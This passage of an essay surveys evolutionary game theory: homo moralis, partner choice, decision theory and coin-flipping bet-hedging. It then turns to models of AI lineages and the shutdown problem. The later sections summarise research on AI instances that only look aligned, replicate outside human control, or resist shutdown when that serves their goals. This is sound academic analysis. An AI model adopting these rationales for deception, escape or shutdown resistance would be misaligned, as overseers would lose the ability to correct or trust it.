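where κ, a number between 0 and 1, equals the assortment *s*. The first term is the person's own payoff given what the partner does. The second is the payoff the person would get if the partner did the same thing.

Alger and Weibull call such a person *homo moralis* and call κ the degree of morality. The second term reminds them of Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow. A person with κ = 0 is a materialist.

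To see why κ should equal *s*, suppose an established population plays *x* and a few newcomers play *y*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *s* and otherwise meets someone who plays *x*, so newcomers earn (1 − *s*) *w*(*y*, *x*) + *s* *w*(*y*, *y*) on average. This is what *homo moralis* maximises when κ = *s*. If the established population already plays the maximising act, newcomers who do anything else earn less.

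On the lake, people with these preferences settle on an effort of 20/(5 + κ). Without assortment (κ = 0), the effort is 4, the same as for materialists. If neighbours are as alike as siblings (κ = 1/2), it is about 3.64, and each person's payoff is about 16.5 instead of 16. If everyone meets only their own type (κ = 1), it is 10/3, the efficient effort.

The result requires a large population in which people meet in pairs and play a game with the same options and payoffs for both sides. People's preferences must not affect whom they meet, apart from the assortment built into the process. People must not know their partner's preferences, but they must know how likely they are to meet each type.

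*Homo moralis* must also have a single best act against the established one, and it is stable only against types that would act differently, because someone who does the same thing for other reasons earns just as much. To show that other types can be displaced, Alger and Weibull assume that nature can produce an individual committed to any given act. Under this assumption, any type that settles on one act is unstable, unless *homo moralis* with κ = *s* could settle on the same act.

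Earlier work found that selection favours materialists when preferences are hidden, but those results cover only the special case of no assortment. With any positive assortment, materialists are unstable if each person's payoff depends on what the other does and extra effort brings diminishing returns. If a person's payoff depends only on their own act, materialists remain stable at any level of assortment, because being matched with someone of the same type doesn't change the payoff.

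Alger and Weibull also let people randomise, which changes the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs above, *homo moralis* sometimes cooperates once *s* exceeds 1/4 and always cooperates once *s* reaches 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with probability (4*s* − 1)/(1 + *s*).

| Assortment *s* | Share of cooperators if people inherit an act | Average payoff | Probability of cooperating for *homo moralis* | Average payoff |
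|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 2.86 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Cooperation starts at a lower level of assortment here because someone who cooperates only occasionally usually benefits a partner who is defecting, and that partner gains 4 rather than the 3 a cooperating partner would gain. But full cooperation needs more assortment, because someone who defects only occasionally gains 2 by defecting and usually takes only 3 from a partner of the same type.

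At *s* = 0.4, people with these preferences would rather randomise than choose either act for certain. If everyone else cooperates with probability 3/7, doing the same is worth 2.10 to them, compared with 2.03 for always defecting and 1.97 for always cooperating. Someone who maximises expected utility never values a gamble above its best possible result. Alger and Weibull note that, for this reason, the preferences of *homo moralis* generally violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

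*Homo moralis* also differs from an altruist. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and everyone hunts hares. An altruist who values the partner's payoff as much as their own still has no reason to hunt the stag, because a lone stag hunter catches nothing and doesn't help the partner. *Homo moralis* hunts the stag if κ is greater than 1/3, because 3κ is then more than 1. If *s* is greater than 1/3, the first stag hunters also meet each other often enough to earn more than the hare hunters, so the population can switch from hares to stags.

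According to Alger and Weibull, these preferences fit behaviour in laboratory experiments. For example, *Homo moralis* would give away some money in games where nothing forces it to, and might refuse low offers in ultimatum games. This is weak evidence, because other preferences, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, could explain the same behaviour.

### When people choose their partners

Assortment may itself result from people's preferences. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu 2026), people choose whom to deal with. An outcome is stable if neither member of any pair wants to break the pair's agreement, and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Partners can agree to toss a coin to decide who does what.

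Wang and Wu first assume that everyone can see everyone else's preferences. Materialists may then get stuck with an inefficient outcome, as when both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People who care only about the pair's total payoff can do very badly against materialists. Suppose a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5. The total is then highest when one person defects and the other cooperates, so someone who cares only about the total is willing to cooperate with a materialist who defects, and gets 0 while the materialist gets 7.

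Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. People with "morally constrained selfish" preferences first want the pair's total to be as high as possible, and then want as much of it as they can get. If two of them have bad deals, they can leave their partners, pair up and toss a coin for the roles, so that each averages 3.5. People with "parochial efficient" preferences want the highest total when they deal with their own type, and get no satisfaction from dealing with any other type.

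When preferences are hidden, only parochial efficient people keep their advantage. People see each other's labels and know how common each type is among people with each label. A morally constrained selfish person may stay in a bad deal because the next partner could be a different type who takes advantage of them. This risk doesn't deter parochial efficient people, because by their own standards they have nothing to lose from such a partner. Wang and Wu prove that in every stable outcome, people pair up only with others who have the same label, and pairs reach the highest total payoff under any label that might include parochial efficient people. Parochial efficient people therefore earn at least as much on average as any competing type, however common each type is.

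With random matching, by contrast, conditional cooperators die out when nobody can recognise them, a result Wang and Wu recall from Güth and Kliemt. Free choice of partners can preserve cooperation even when nobody sees preferences directly, because the pairs that form reveal information about their members' types. But the theorem describes only what happens once nobody wants to change partners, not how a population would get there. It also assumes that finding a new partner doesn't lower anyone's payoff.

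Unlike *homo moralis*, who trades off two goals, Wang and Wu's winners, parochial efficient people, don't compromise between their own payoff and the pair's total. For any fixed weighting of these two payoffs, Wang and Wu find a game in which people who use it do worse than a competitor. In earlier work that they describe, Jonathan Newton let assortment evolve and found that people with κ = 1 can prevail if they also match with their own type.

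### Cooperation as good news about one's partner

Whether a rational agent would choose a cooperative disposition depends on why like meets like. If people choose partners by disposition, a pill that made a materialist visibly cooperative would attract better partners, so it could be worth taking. But if two siblings are alike because they take after the same parent, a pill taken by one doesn't change the other. The materialist would lose 1 or 2 in payoff by cooperating and gain nothing, even though selection favours cooperation between siblings.

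This conflict resembles a dispute between two theories of rational choice. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the act would bring about, so if nothing the agent does can affect whether the partner cooperates, the agent uses the same probability of cooperation for both acts.

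Suppose there are a thousand people, half of them cooperators, with an assortment of 0.6. They meet and earn the following payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cooperators | 400 get 3 each | 100 get 0 each | 2.4 |
| 500 defectors | 100 get 5 each | 400 get 1 each | 1.8 |

Cooperators do better on average than defectors, but a defector does better than a cooperator who has the same kind of partner. An evidential reasoner who takes their act as a sign of what the partner will do compares the averages and cooperates, while a causal reasoner compares the payoffs for each kind of partner and defects. Selection also acts on the averages, so at this level of assortment cooperators eventually take over. Everyone then earns 3, whereas a population of causal reasoners concerned only with their own payoff would earn 1 each.

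Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), argued that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolutionary games in which encounters are correlated. The later paper explains that when pairs form at random, one can calculate a type's average payoff from the share of each type in the population, as in Leonard Savage's formula for expected utility. When they don't, one has to use the chance of meeting each type given one's own type, as in Jeffrey's formula. The philosopher Elliott Sober also argued in the 1990s that models of rational agents can give wrong predictions when encounters are correlated.

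It doesn't follow that cooperating is rational. Jeffrey's formula gives the average payoff of a whole type, and an individual deciding what to do isn't a type. Skyrms writes that strategies are the real players in evolutionary game theory, and that they persist while individuals come and go. A defender of causal decision theory can add that the cooperators in the table did better only because they had better partners. Each of the 400 who met a cooperator could have had 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

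An evidential reasoner can reply that a way of deciding should be judged by how well the people who use it do, but this doesn't help in the sibling case if people know their own inclinations. Suppose a woman knows that she has inherited an inclination to cooperate, and so expects her partner to cooperate with probability 0.8. Defecting after thinking it over doesn't change what she knows about her inheritance, so her estimate stays the same. She expects 4.2 from defecting and 2.4 from cooperating, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting too, even though selection still favours the inclination to cooperate. The theory and selection agree only if the act itself gives her new information about her partner.

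Selection can also be described causally. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares two mathematically equivalent methods of calculating how altruism evolves. One counts the help an individual can expect to receive, given its type. The other, inclusive fitness, counts the effects of the individual's own acts on others, weighted by relatedness. The paper argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly, and that it resembles causal decision theory in structure.

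For example, suppose cooperating always lowers one's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. A causal reasoner who gives the partner's payoff a weight of *s* will cooperate if 4*s* is greater than 1, which is Hamilton's rule, without having to treat the act as evidence about the partner. The same approach works in the Prisoner's Dilemma above if people can randomise. Causal reasoners who give their partner's payoff a weight of 0.4 settle on cooperating with probability 3/7, as *homo moralis* does at *s* = 0.4.

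Selection can't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because it doesn't distinguish between ways of reasoning that lead to the same acts. Evidential reasoning about one's own payoff and causal reasoning that also values the partner's payoff can do so. But the sibling case shows that selection can favour cooperation that a causal reasoner concerned only with their own payoff would reject.

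### Clones and identical programs

Clones who always meet each other have an assortment of 1, so cooperating clones get 3 each and defecting clones get 1 each. In 1971, Hamilton suggested testing which act selection favours by adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by relatedness, to each individual's own. This correctly shows that cooperation and defection do equally well in his example with siblings. For clones, the test values the partner's payoff as much as one's own, which can give the wrong answer.

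Skyrms applies the test to clones who get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The adjusted payoffs are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 for each when the two act differently. Under these payoffs, a clone should defect if most others cooperate. But clones inherit the same act as their partners, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2. Skyrms attributes the mistake to multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs instead of by the difference that a partner's cooperation makes.

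The adjusted payoffs give the right answer if the clones can randomize independently. Each clone then does best by cooperating with probability 2/3, as *homo moralis* does with κ = 1. The clones average 3.33 because they sometimes act differently from each other, and the pair's total is highest when they do.

Two copies of a program that receive the same input and don't use randomness are like clones with the same inherited act. If the program reasons causally about its own payoff, both copies defect and get 1 each. If it reasons evidentially, both cooperate and get 3 each. Knowing one's own inclination weakened the case for cooperating with a sibling, because either sibling can overrule a shared inclination by thinking it over. It doesn't weaken the case here, because the copies share the thinking itself and so reach the same conclusion. Even a program that reasons causally would have reason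 to adopt a policy of cooperating with its copies if it could do so before being copied, because that choice would cause both copies' actions.

Identical copies don't guarantee assortment across a whole population, though. If copies mostly deal with other programs, *s* can be low even though any two copies would act alike. If copies deal only with each other, *s* is 1, and by Hamilton's rule selection favours any act that raises other copies' fitness by more than it lowers the performer's, even if the performer doesn't survive.

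## Randomised choice when risks are shared

A lineage whose members all act alike can do better than its rivals for many generations and then die out in a single generation if a drought or a faulty software update hits every member at once. When risks are shared in this way, selection can favour a disposition to act at random, whereas an agent that deliberates about its own number of offspring would pick the same act every time.

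### Good years and bad years

Suppose a creature lives for one year and can leave copies of itself in two ways. Act A leaves three copies in a good year and none in a bad year. Act B always leaves one. Half the years are good, nobody knows in advance which ones, and a good year is good for every creature. An agent that wants the highest average number of copies picks A, which averages 1.5, compared with 1 for B.

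If all members of a lineage always pick A, the lineage triples in every good year and dies out in the first bad one. Its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. If they always pick B, the lineage stays the same size.

If each member of a large lineage independently picks A with probability *f*, a share *f* of the lineage picks A each year. The lineage multiplies by 3*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 2*f* in a good year and by 1 − *f* in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by (1 + 2*f*)(1 − *f*) = 1 + *f* − 2*f*², which is largest when *f* is 1/4.

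| Probability of A | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | +6% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 3/4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 | −21% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | dies out |

The average factor keeps rising with *f*, but typical growth does not. A lineage that plays A half the time has an average factor of 1.25, so its expected size after a hundred years is almost five billion times its starting size. But if fifty of those years are good and fifty are bad, it ends at its starting size, while the lineage that plays A a quarter of the time grows about 360-fold. The high average comes from very unlikely cases in which good years far outnumber bad ones.

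A lineage's size is multiplied by a growth factor each year, so the logarithms of these factors add up. Over many independent years, the average of these logarithms approaches its expected value. A lineage with a higher expected logarithm of growth than a rival therefore eventually outnumbers it by any given factor. Under shared risk, selection thus maximises the expected logarithm of growth rather than the expected number of offspring.

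If creatures had good and bad years independently of one another, the lineage would multiply by 1 + *f*/2 every year. Always playing A would then be best, and the lineage would grow by half each year.

### Coin-flipping in biology and economics

In 1982, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described this kind of disposition as adaptive "coin-flipping". They applied the idea to eggs in *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics* (Kaplan and Cooper 1984). They point out that egg size and clutch size can vary a great deal within populations of cold-blooded vertebrates, which is hard to explain if selection favours one best average, and they use amphibian data to develop the coin-flipping alternative.

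The same mathematics applies to investment, and *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper 2013) uses this parallel to explain the biology. A gambler might repeatedly bet part of her wealth on a coin toss that either triples the stake or loses it. Her wealth grows fastest in the long run if she bets a quarter of it each time, for the same reason that the lineage plays A a quarter of the time.

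Economists reached the result by studying attitudes to risk. Robson and Robalino describe a 1996 model in which Robson compared individuals who face the same odds, some with independent luck and some with shared luck. Those with independent luck do better in the long run, so selection should make people more averse to shared risks than to private ones. According to Robson and Robalino, experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino found such a difference even when participants shared the risk only with others in the laboratory. This fits the theory, but people may dislike shared risks for other reasons, such as the prospect that nobody will be left to help.

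The result depends on a single draw determining a whole generation's reproduction. Robson and Robalino report an objection by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, who found that the difference between shared and private risk disappears if births and deaths are continuous and independent of age. Growth rates then add up over time, so long-run growth changes in proportion to how often individuals play A, and mixing brings no gain. Robson and Larry Samuelson later showed that the difference generally returns when birth and death rates depend on age, though selection need not then favour private risk. The argument for randomised choice is therefore strongest for creatures that reproduce once and then die.

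In 2011, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo gave a general formula for two acts when each does better than the other in one state of the world. Let *q* be the probability of a good year. Suppose A leaves *a*₁ copies in a good year and *a*₂ in a bad one, and B leaves *b*₁ and *b*₂. The lineage that grows fastest plays A with probability

*q* *b*₂/(*b*₂ − *a*₂) + (1 − *q*) *b*₁/(*b*₁ − *a*₁),

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. For the example above, it gives 1/2 × 1/(1 − 0) + 1/2 × 1/(1 − 3) = 1/4. If each act leaves copies only in its own state, the formula gives *q*. The lineage then plays each act exactly as often as that act succeeds, which Brennan and Lo call probability matching.

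### Whether coin-flipping is irrational

In Cooper and Kaplan's account, three-quarters of the lineage's members play B and leave one copy each, although A yields 1.5 on average. Biologists have called this coin-flipping altruism, because these members appear to accept fewer offspring for the good of the lineage.

The biologist Grafen rejects this description in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*. He argues that one should measure an individual's success relative to the population, because what matters in the long run is the share of later generations descended from that individual. One offspring in a population of ten is a larger share than a thousand offspring in a population of a million.

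If nearly everyone plays A a quarter of the time, the population multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.75 in a bad one. An individual who plays A has 3/1.5 = 2 times the average success in a good year and none in a bad year, for an expected value of 1. An individual who plays B has 1/1.5 = 2/3 of the average in a good year and 1/0.75 = 4/3 in a bad year, which also averages 1, so neither makes a sacrifice. The copy that B leaves in a bad year counts for more because there are fewer others.

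A brings greater expected relative success than B when less than a quarter of the population plays A, and B does when more than a quarter plays A. A population of individuals who deliberate about their expected share of the next generation would therefore also end up with a quarter playing A.

Grafen uses relative success to challenge the common explanation that coin-flippers avoid variation in their own number of offspring. In his example, wet and dry years are equally likely, and a mother divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet years and offspring that survive only in dry ones. Mothers who always split their effort equally have the same number of survivors every year. Other mothers toss a coin to decide which kind of offspring to favour, by the same margin either way. Their number of survivors varies but has the same mean, and the variation cancels out across a large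 lineage, so selection favours neither type.

Considering relative success solves only part of the problem. When a quarter of the population plays A, always playing A also has an expected relative success of 1, so an agent that maximises its expected share has no reason to avoid it. But a lineage that always plays A still dies out in the first bad year. Expected shares can explain how common A will be in the population, but only the growth calculation explains why each lineage needs to vary its behaviour.

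The economists Heller and Nehama list a relative-success criterion like Grafen's alongside another in which agents treat the two kinds of risk differently. These agents average over private risks as usual, then take the logarithm of the result for each outcome of the shared risk and average those logarithms. In the example, they value playing A with probability *f* at ½ log(1 + 2*f*) + ½ log(1 − *f*). This is about 0.06 when *f* is 1/4, 0 when they always play B, and minus infinity when they always play A.

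Like *homo moralis*, agents of this second kind can prefer a random mixture of two acts to either act alone, so they don't maximise expected utility. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, argues that selection under risk resembles other theories of choice more closely than it resembles expected utility theory. He follows the economist Maurice Allais, who thought people have reason to avoid a gamble both because extra money is worth less and less to them and, separately, because they dislike the spread of outcomes itself.

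Okasha finds the same two reasons in evolution. A forager may do better with five units of food for certain than with an even chance of one or nine because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, as in the square-root example in the first section. Variation in the number of offspring can also count against the gamble, independently of this effect. Orr (2007), in *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, similarly likens selection to an investor who trades off a higher average return against a lower variance.

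Foresight was enough for a responder to choose anger, by taking the pill before the offer came, but it isn't enough to make an agent choose to be a coin-flipper. Over ten years, a lineage that always plays A has an expected size of about 58 times its starting size, because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing 59,049-fold. The expected size of a coin-flipping lineage is only 3.2 times its starting size. An agent that wants the largest expected number of descendants should therefore always play A, however far ahead it looks, even though it will almost certainly have none. An agent that wants its lineage to last, or to grow as fast as it typically can, should choose to be a coin-flipper. Any disagreement between selection and deliberation here comes from the agent's goal rather than from poor planning.

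### Copies of one AI system

Copies of an AI system usually share weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves) and often infrastructure, so a fault can affect all of them. Andrew Lo and his co-authors applied the 2011 framework to such systems in three papers dated November 2026.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. In any one generation, it rewards the same act for every copy. Copies that chose that act multiply, and the others leave no copies.

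When all copies in a generation face the same outcome, the fastest-growing lineage completes the task 80 per cent of the time. Each of its copies is rewarded only 68 per cent of the time, whereas a copy that always completes the task is rewarded 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage whose copies always complete the task dies out in the first generation that rewards not completing it, which arrives after five generations on average. If a different customer judged each copy independently, always completing the task would be best. If all copies share the same outcome in half of the generations, the lineage grows fastest by completing the task about 88 per cent of the time.

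A test environment that rewards only task completion favours copies that always complete the task, and these copies die out once conduct also affects reward. If humans never reward the task in a certain situation, the best lineage never completes it there, so matching can produce strict rules as well as mixtures. Brennan and colleagues stress that copies adapt to what the environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value.

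### Help as insurance

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines' existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would produce this result. Dependence alone is not enough, because a thriving human population can support AI lineages whether or not they helped it. A lineage that helps is then at a disadvantage to competitors that get the same benefit without helping. Helping can spread only if humans treat the helpers differently, and Lo and Zhao argue that this can happen when AI systems fail together and humans decide which to bring back.

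Their model makes these assumptions:

- An AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage consists of instances that share an inherited policy, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, roughly three months to a year.
- Each instance either helps humans, which uses up a share *c* of its resources, or spends everything on replicating itself. The inherited trait is the probability *f* of helping. Lo and Zhao call helping instances aligned and the others self-directed.
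- In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies, and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*).
- With probability *p*, a shock hits every instance in a cycle. Instances then leave copies only through restoration. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is between 1/2 and 1. The lineage may also have some ability to restore its own instances. Let *k* be this ability as a fraction of what human restoration provides.
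- In normal cycles, humans may give instances extra resources worth *mB* copies, with the same probabilities *s* and 1 − *s*.

Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if humans make no distinction between the two kinds of instance and 1 if they never make a mistake. Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the probability of helping that maximises the lineage's long-run growth, provided that humans can restore at least something:

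- If *s* is 1/2, the lineage never helps.
- If *s* is above 1/2 and *rB* is at least *c*, all instances help. Rewards in normal cycles cover the cost, much as in Hamilton's rule, and no insurance motive is needed.
- If *s* is above 1/2 and *rB* is less than *c*, the share that helps is

*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*k*/*r*,

or 0 or 1 if this number falls outside that range.

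The first term is the value of helping as insurance. It rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the net cost of helping. The second term reduces this value because humans sometimes restore instances that did nothing for them, and the third reduces it because the lineage can restore itself.

Suppose shocks come once in fifty cycles on average and helping uses up a tenth of an instance's resources. Suppose also that humans never make mistakes and give no rewards in normal cycles, and that the lineage can't restore itself. The formula gives 0.02/0.1, so a fifth of the instances help. If *m* is 1.1 and each restored instance leaves one copy, this lineage grows by about 4 per cent per cycle in the long run. A lineage in which every instance helps shrinks by about 1 per cent per cycle. A lineage in which none help grows by 10 per cent per cycle until the first shock, which comes after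 fifty cycles on average, and then dies out.

A deliberating instance that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would not help, because it can expect about 0.99 copies if it helps and 1.08 if it doesn't. An AI system that cared about the survival of its lineage would have a reason to make a fifth of the instances help, but it would have the same reason to look for a way to protect the lineage that gives up fewer expected copies.

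### Accurate targeting and dependence on humans

If humans provide restoration but no rewards in normal cycles, the formula simplifies to *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/*r*. The share that helps can never exceed *p*/*c*, so insurance produces little help when shocks are rare compared with its cost. With the same values as above (*p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1), it is:

| How accurately humans target (*s*) | No self-restoration (*k* = 0) | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.1 |
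|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a lineage that cannot restore itself at all, selection favours helping only if *s* is greater than ((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*)/((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*), which is about 0.855 here. Below this, humans restore too many instances that didn't help. Even with perfect targeting, selection stops favouring help once *k* reaches *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), or about 0.20, meaning that an AI lineage has about a fifth of humans' ability to restore it.

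Lo and Zhao consider two ways in which lineages could pass this point. In one, a lineage can use resources to restore itself instead of helping, and selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. If shocks come once in twenty cycles, helping uses a tenth of a lineage's resources and *s* is 0.95, about 45 per cent of instances help as long as human help gives more protection per unit. If self-restoration gives even slightly more, no instances help. The lineage still uses about 4.5 per cent of its resources for protection, but humans no longer benefit.

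The other way requires no new technology. If humans can restore only a limited total amount, each instance can expect less as the AI population grows, so *k* rises. With perfect targeting, a lineage that starts with *k* = 0.02 would stop helping after its population grew a little more than tenfold. If AI lineages can also grow without human help, selection eventually and permanently stops favouring help.

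Targeting may disappear on the human side too. It requires people to check how AI systems behave and direct restoration accordingly, but everyone may benefit from the help that results. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans inherit a tendency to target or not. If both types benefit equally, those who target have fewer descendants and die out, and the AI lineages no longer benefit from helping. If those who target keep enough of the benefit, targeting can persist, but only when enough people do it from the start or AI's influence grows quickly.

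This part of the model is less convincing than the rest. Laws, contracts and companies determine how people treat AI systems, and these change much faster than inherited traits. People have an incentive to leave the checking to others even without natural selection, and institutions can counter it by requiring everyone to contribute.

### Too little help for human survival

Selection could favour some help, but not enough. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at a fixed rate plus an effect of AI activity. The effect per unit of activity is *fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*, where *b* is the benefit from an aligned instance and *d* is the harm from a self-directed one. This effect has more weight as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans.

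If this weight can grow without limit, humans need the share of helping instances to exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*). If self-directed instances do as much harm as aligned ones do good, more than half must help. With the values above, the share never exceeds a fifth. If AI systems can also outgrow humans without human restoration, Lo and Zhao prove that both populations keep growing when the share is above the required level, and that the human population declines to zero when it is below.

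A larger human population may be able to restore more systems, which makes helping more valuable and so benefits humans. A smaller population can have the reverse effect, so luck can matter. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, the share of helping instances passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent. One of the successful runs had five shocks in the first human generation, which slowed the growth of AI long enough for the human population to gain strength. Another run had only one shock, and its human population declined towards zero.

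AI lineages' complete dependence on humans gives humans some protection. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population doesn't tend to zero if AI lineages can't restore themselves and human restoration weakens as the human population shrinks. Fewer humans restore fewer systems after each shock, so the AI population also falls and does less harm.

Since nobody knows the real values, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems can't restore themselves and humans give no normal rewards. The share that helped exceeded the required level in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Making one range more favourable raised this to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and making four more favourable at once raised it to 99.7 per cent. With normal rewards worth a fifth of an instance's usual yield, the figure was 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these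 percentages are not probabilities of what will happen, but the results suggest that regular rewards for good behaviour may matter more than insurance against rare failures.

### Penalties and what follows them

Humans currently decide which AI systems to deploy, so they can make fewer copies of instances they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao add two ways for an instance to avoid this penalty: it can spend resources to look aligned while serving itself, or to replicate outside human control. Humans also misjudge some instances.

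Suppose that helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, looking aligned uses 15 per cent, escaping control uses 20 per cent and humans misjudge one instance in ten. Selection then favours genuine helpers only if the penalty for being judged misaligned removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an instance's copies. Self-directed instances do better if the penalty is smaller. If it is larger, instances that only look aligned do better, because humans mistakenly penalise some genuine helpers but not these impostors.

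When humans use penalties to make AIs helpful, the help lasts only if something else rewards it after the penalties end. Lo and Zhao found that the population then moves towards the share of helpful activity given by their theorem, but it can do so slowly. They simulated three cases after a period of penalties and rewards, with fifty AI generations to each human generation. On average, at least 87 per cent of AI activity was still helpful during the first human generation afterwards, though selection favoured shares of 48, 38 and 20 per cent. The population took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to those shares. People who watched only the early period could easily conclude that the help would last.

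### Objections to the model

The insurance argument depends on humans restoring the systems that helped them. In practice, the companies that own AI systems usually decide what to restart after a failure, and they may prefer the systems that earn the most revenue. Helping humans in this model means giving up resources such as revenue, so companies with that preference would favour self-directed instances, reversing the result. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems.

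A shock in the model is also more severe than an ordinary outage, because an instance that nobody restores leaves no copies. Developers can store an AI model's weights in several places and restart all instances from a backup, whatever each one did before. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that fit their definition, so *p* remains highly uncertain. The limit *p*/*c* also changes with the length of the cycle, because *p* and *c* are defined per cycle.

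Most of the results assume that AI populations have already reached the share that selection favours. Selection alone can take many generations to produce that share, especially when the favoured type is rare, but copies that learn can reach it faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone, populations that also pass on what individuals learn, and populations that also generate and test variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, adaptation is fastest with testing and slowest with selection alone. But if the test measures the wrong thing, more testing leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

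The most important assumption is that instances of one lineage decide independently. A lineage can insure itself only if some instances help while others don't, but copies of the same program in the same situation may all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao analyse the opposite case, in which all instances act alike in every cycle. The average logarithm of growth is then a weighted average of the values for always helping and never helping, so randomising brings no benefit, and selection favours one or the other.

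With the earlier values, selection would then favour help only if humans targeted restoration with more than 99.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.5 per cent for independent instances. Even with perfect targeting, the lineage's ability to restore itself would have to be less than about 0.6 per cent of humans' ability to do so, compared with 20 per cent for independent instances. Within these limits, every instance would help, rather than a fifth of them, and outside them none would.

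## Whether self-preservation and goal preservation survive selection

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance that helps people leaves fewer copies of itself, but its lineage is more likely to last as a result. The interests of an instance and its lineage can therefore conflict. This matters for self-preservation and goal preservation, two of the drives Omohundro predicted, because the argument for them is about what a single agent has reason to do, while selection depends on how many copies a type leaves.

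### When a goal gives a reason to stay on

A deliberating agent values its survival only as far as it advances the agent's goals. Suppose an AI system wants as many bridges inspected as possible, and expects to inspect 40 more if it keeps running. If its operators plan to shut it down without replacing it, it has a reason to stop them. If they plan to replace it with a system that will inspect 60, it has a reason to shut itself down. Once it has inspected every bridge, it has no reason to prefer either running or shutting down. But if it sees a one in a hundred chance that it missed a bridge, it still has a slight reason to keep running and check.

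*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a general version of this, which Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working back from what it would do later, and cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

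The theorem doesn't settle which preference is more common. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Gallow, who asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow finds that such an agent leans towards choices that preserve its desires and leave more options open, but is no more likely than not to promote its own survival.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a different result in 2023, in a model that Thorstad also describes. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a function favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent could return to repeatedly produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent hardly discounts the future. There may be many such states but only one way of being off, so most of the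 functions favour staying on.

Thorstad objects that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. He also points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a request to shut down suggests that the people making it expect harm if the agent goes on. For example, his dog prefers to keep something disgusting in its mouth until he asks it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it.

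Thorstad's objections weaken the claim that capable agents will generally resist shutdown, but they don't affect the underlying logic that a deliberating agent protects itself if and only if it expects that to further its goals.

### Creatures that give up their lives

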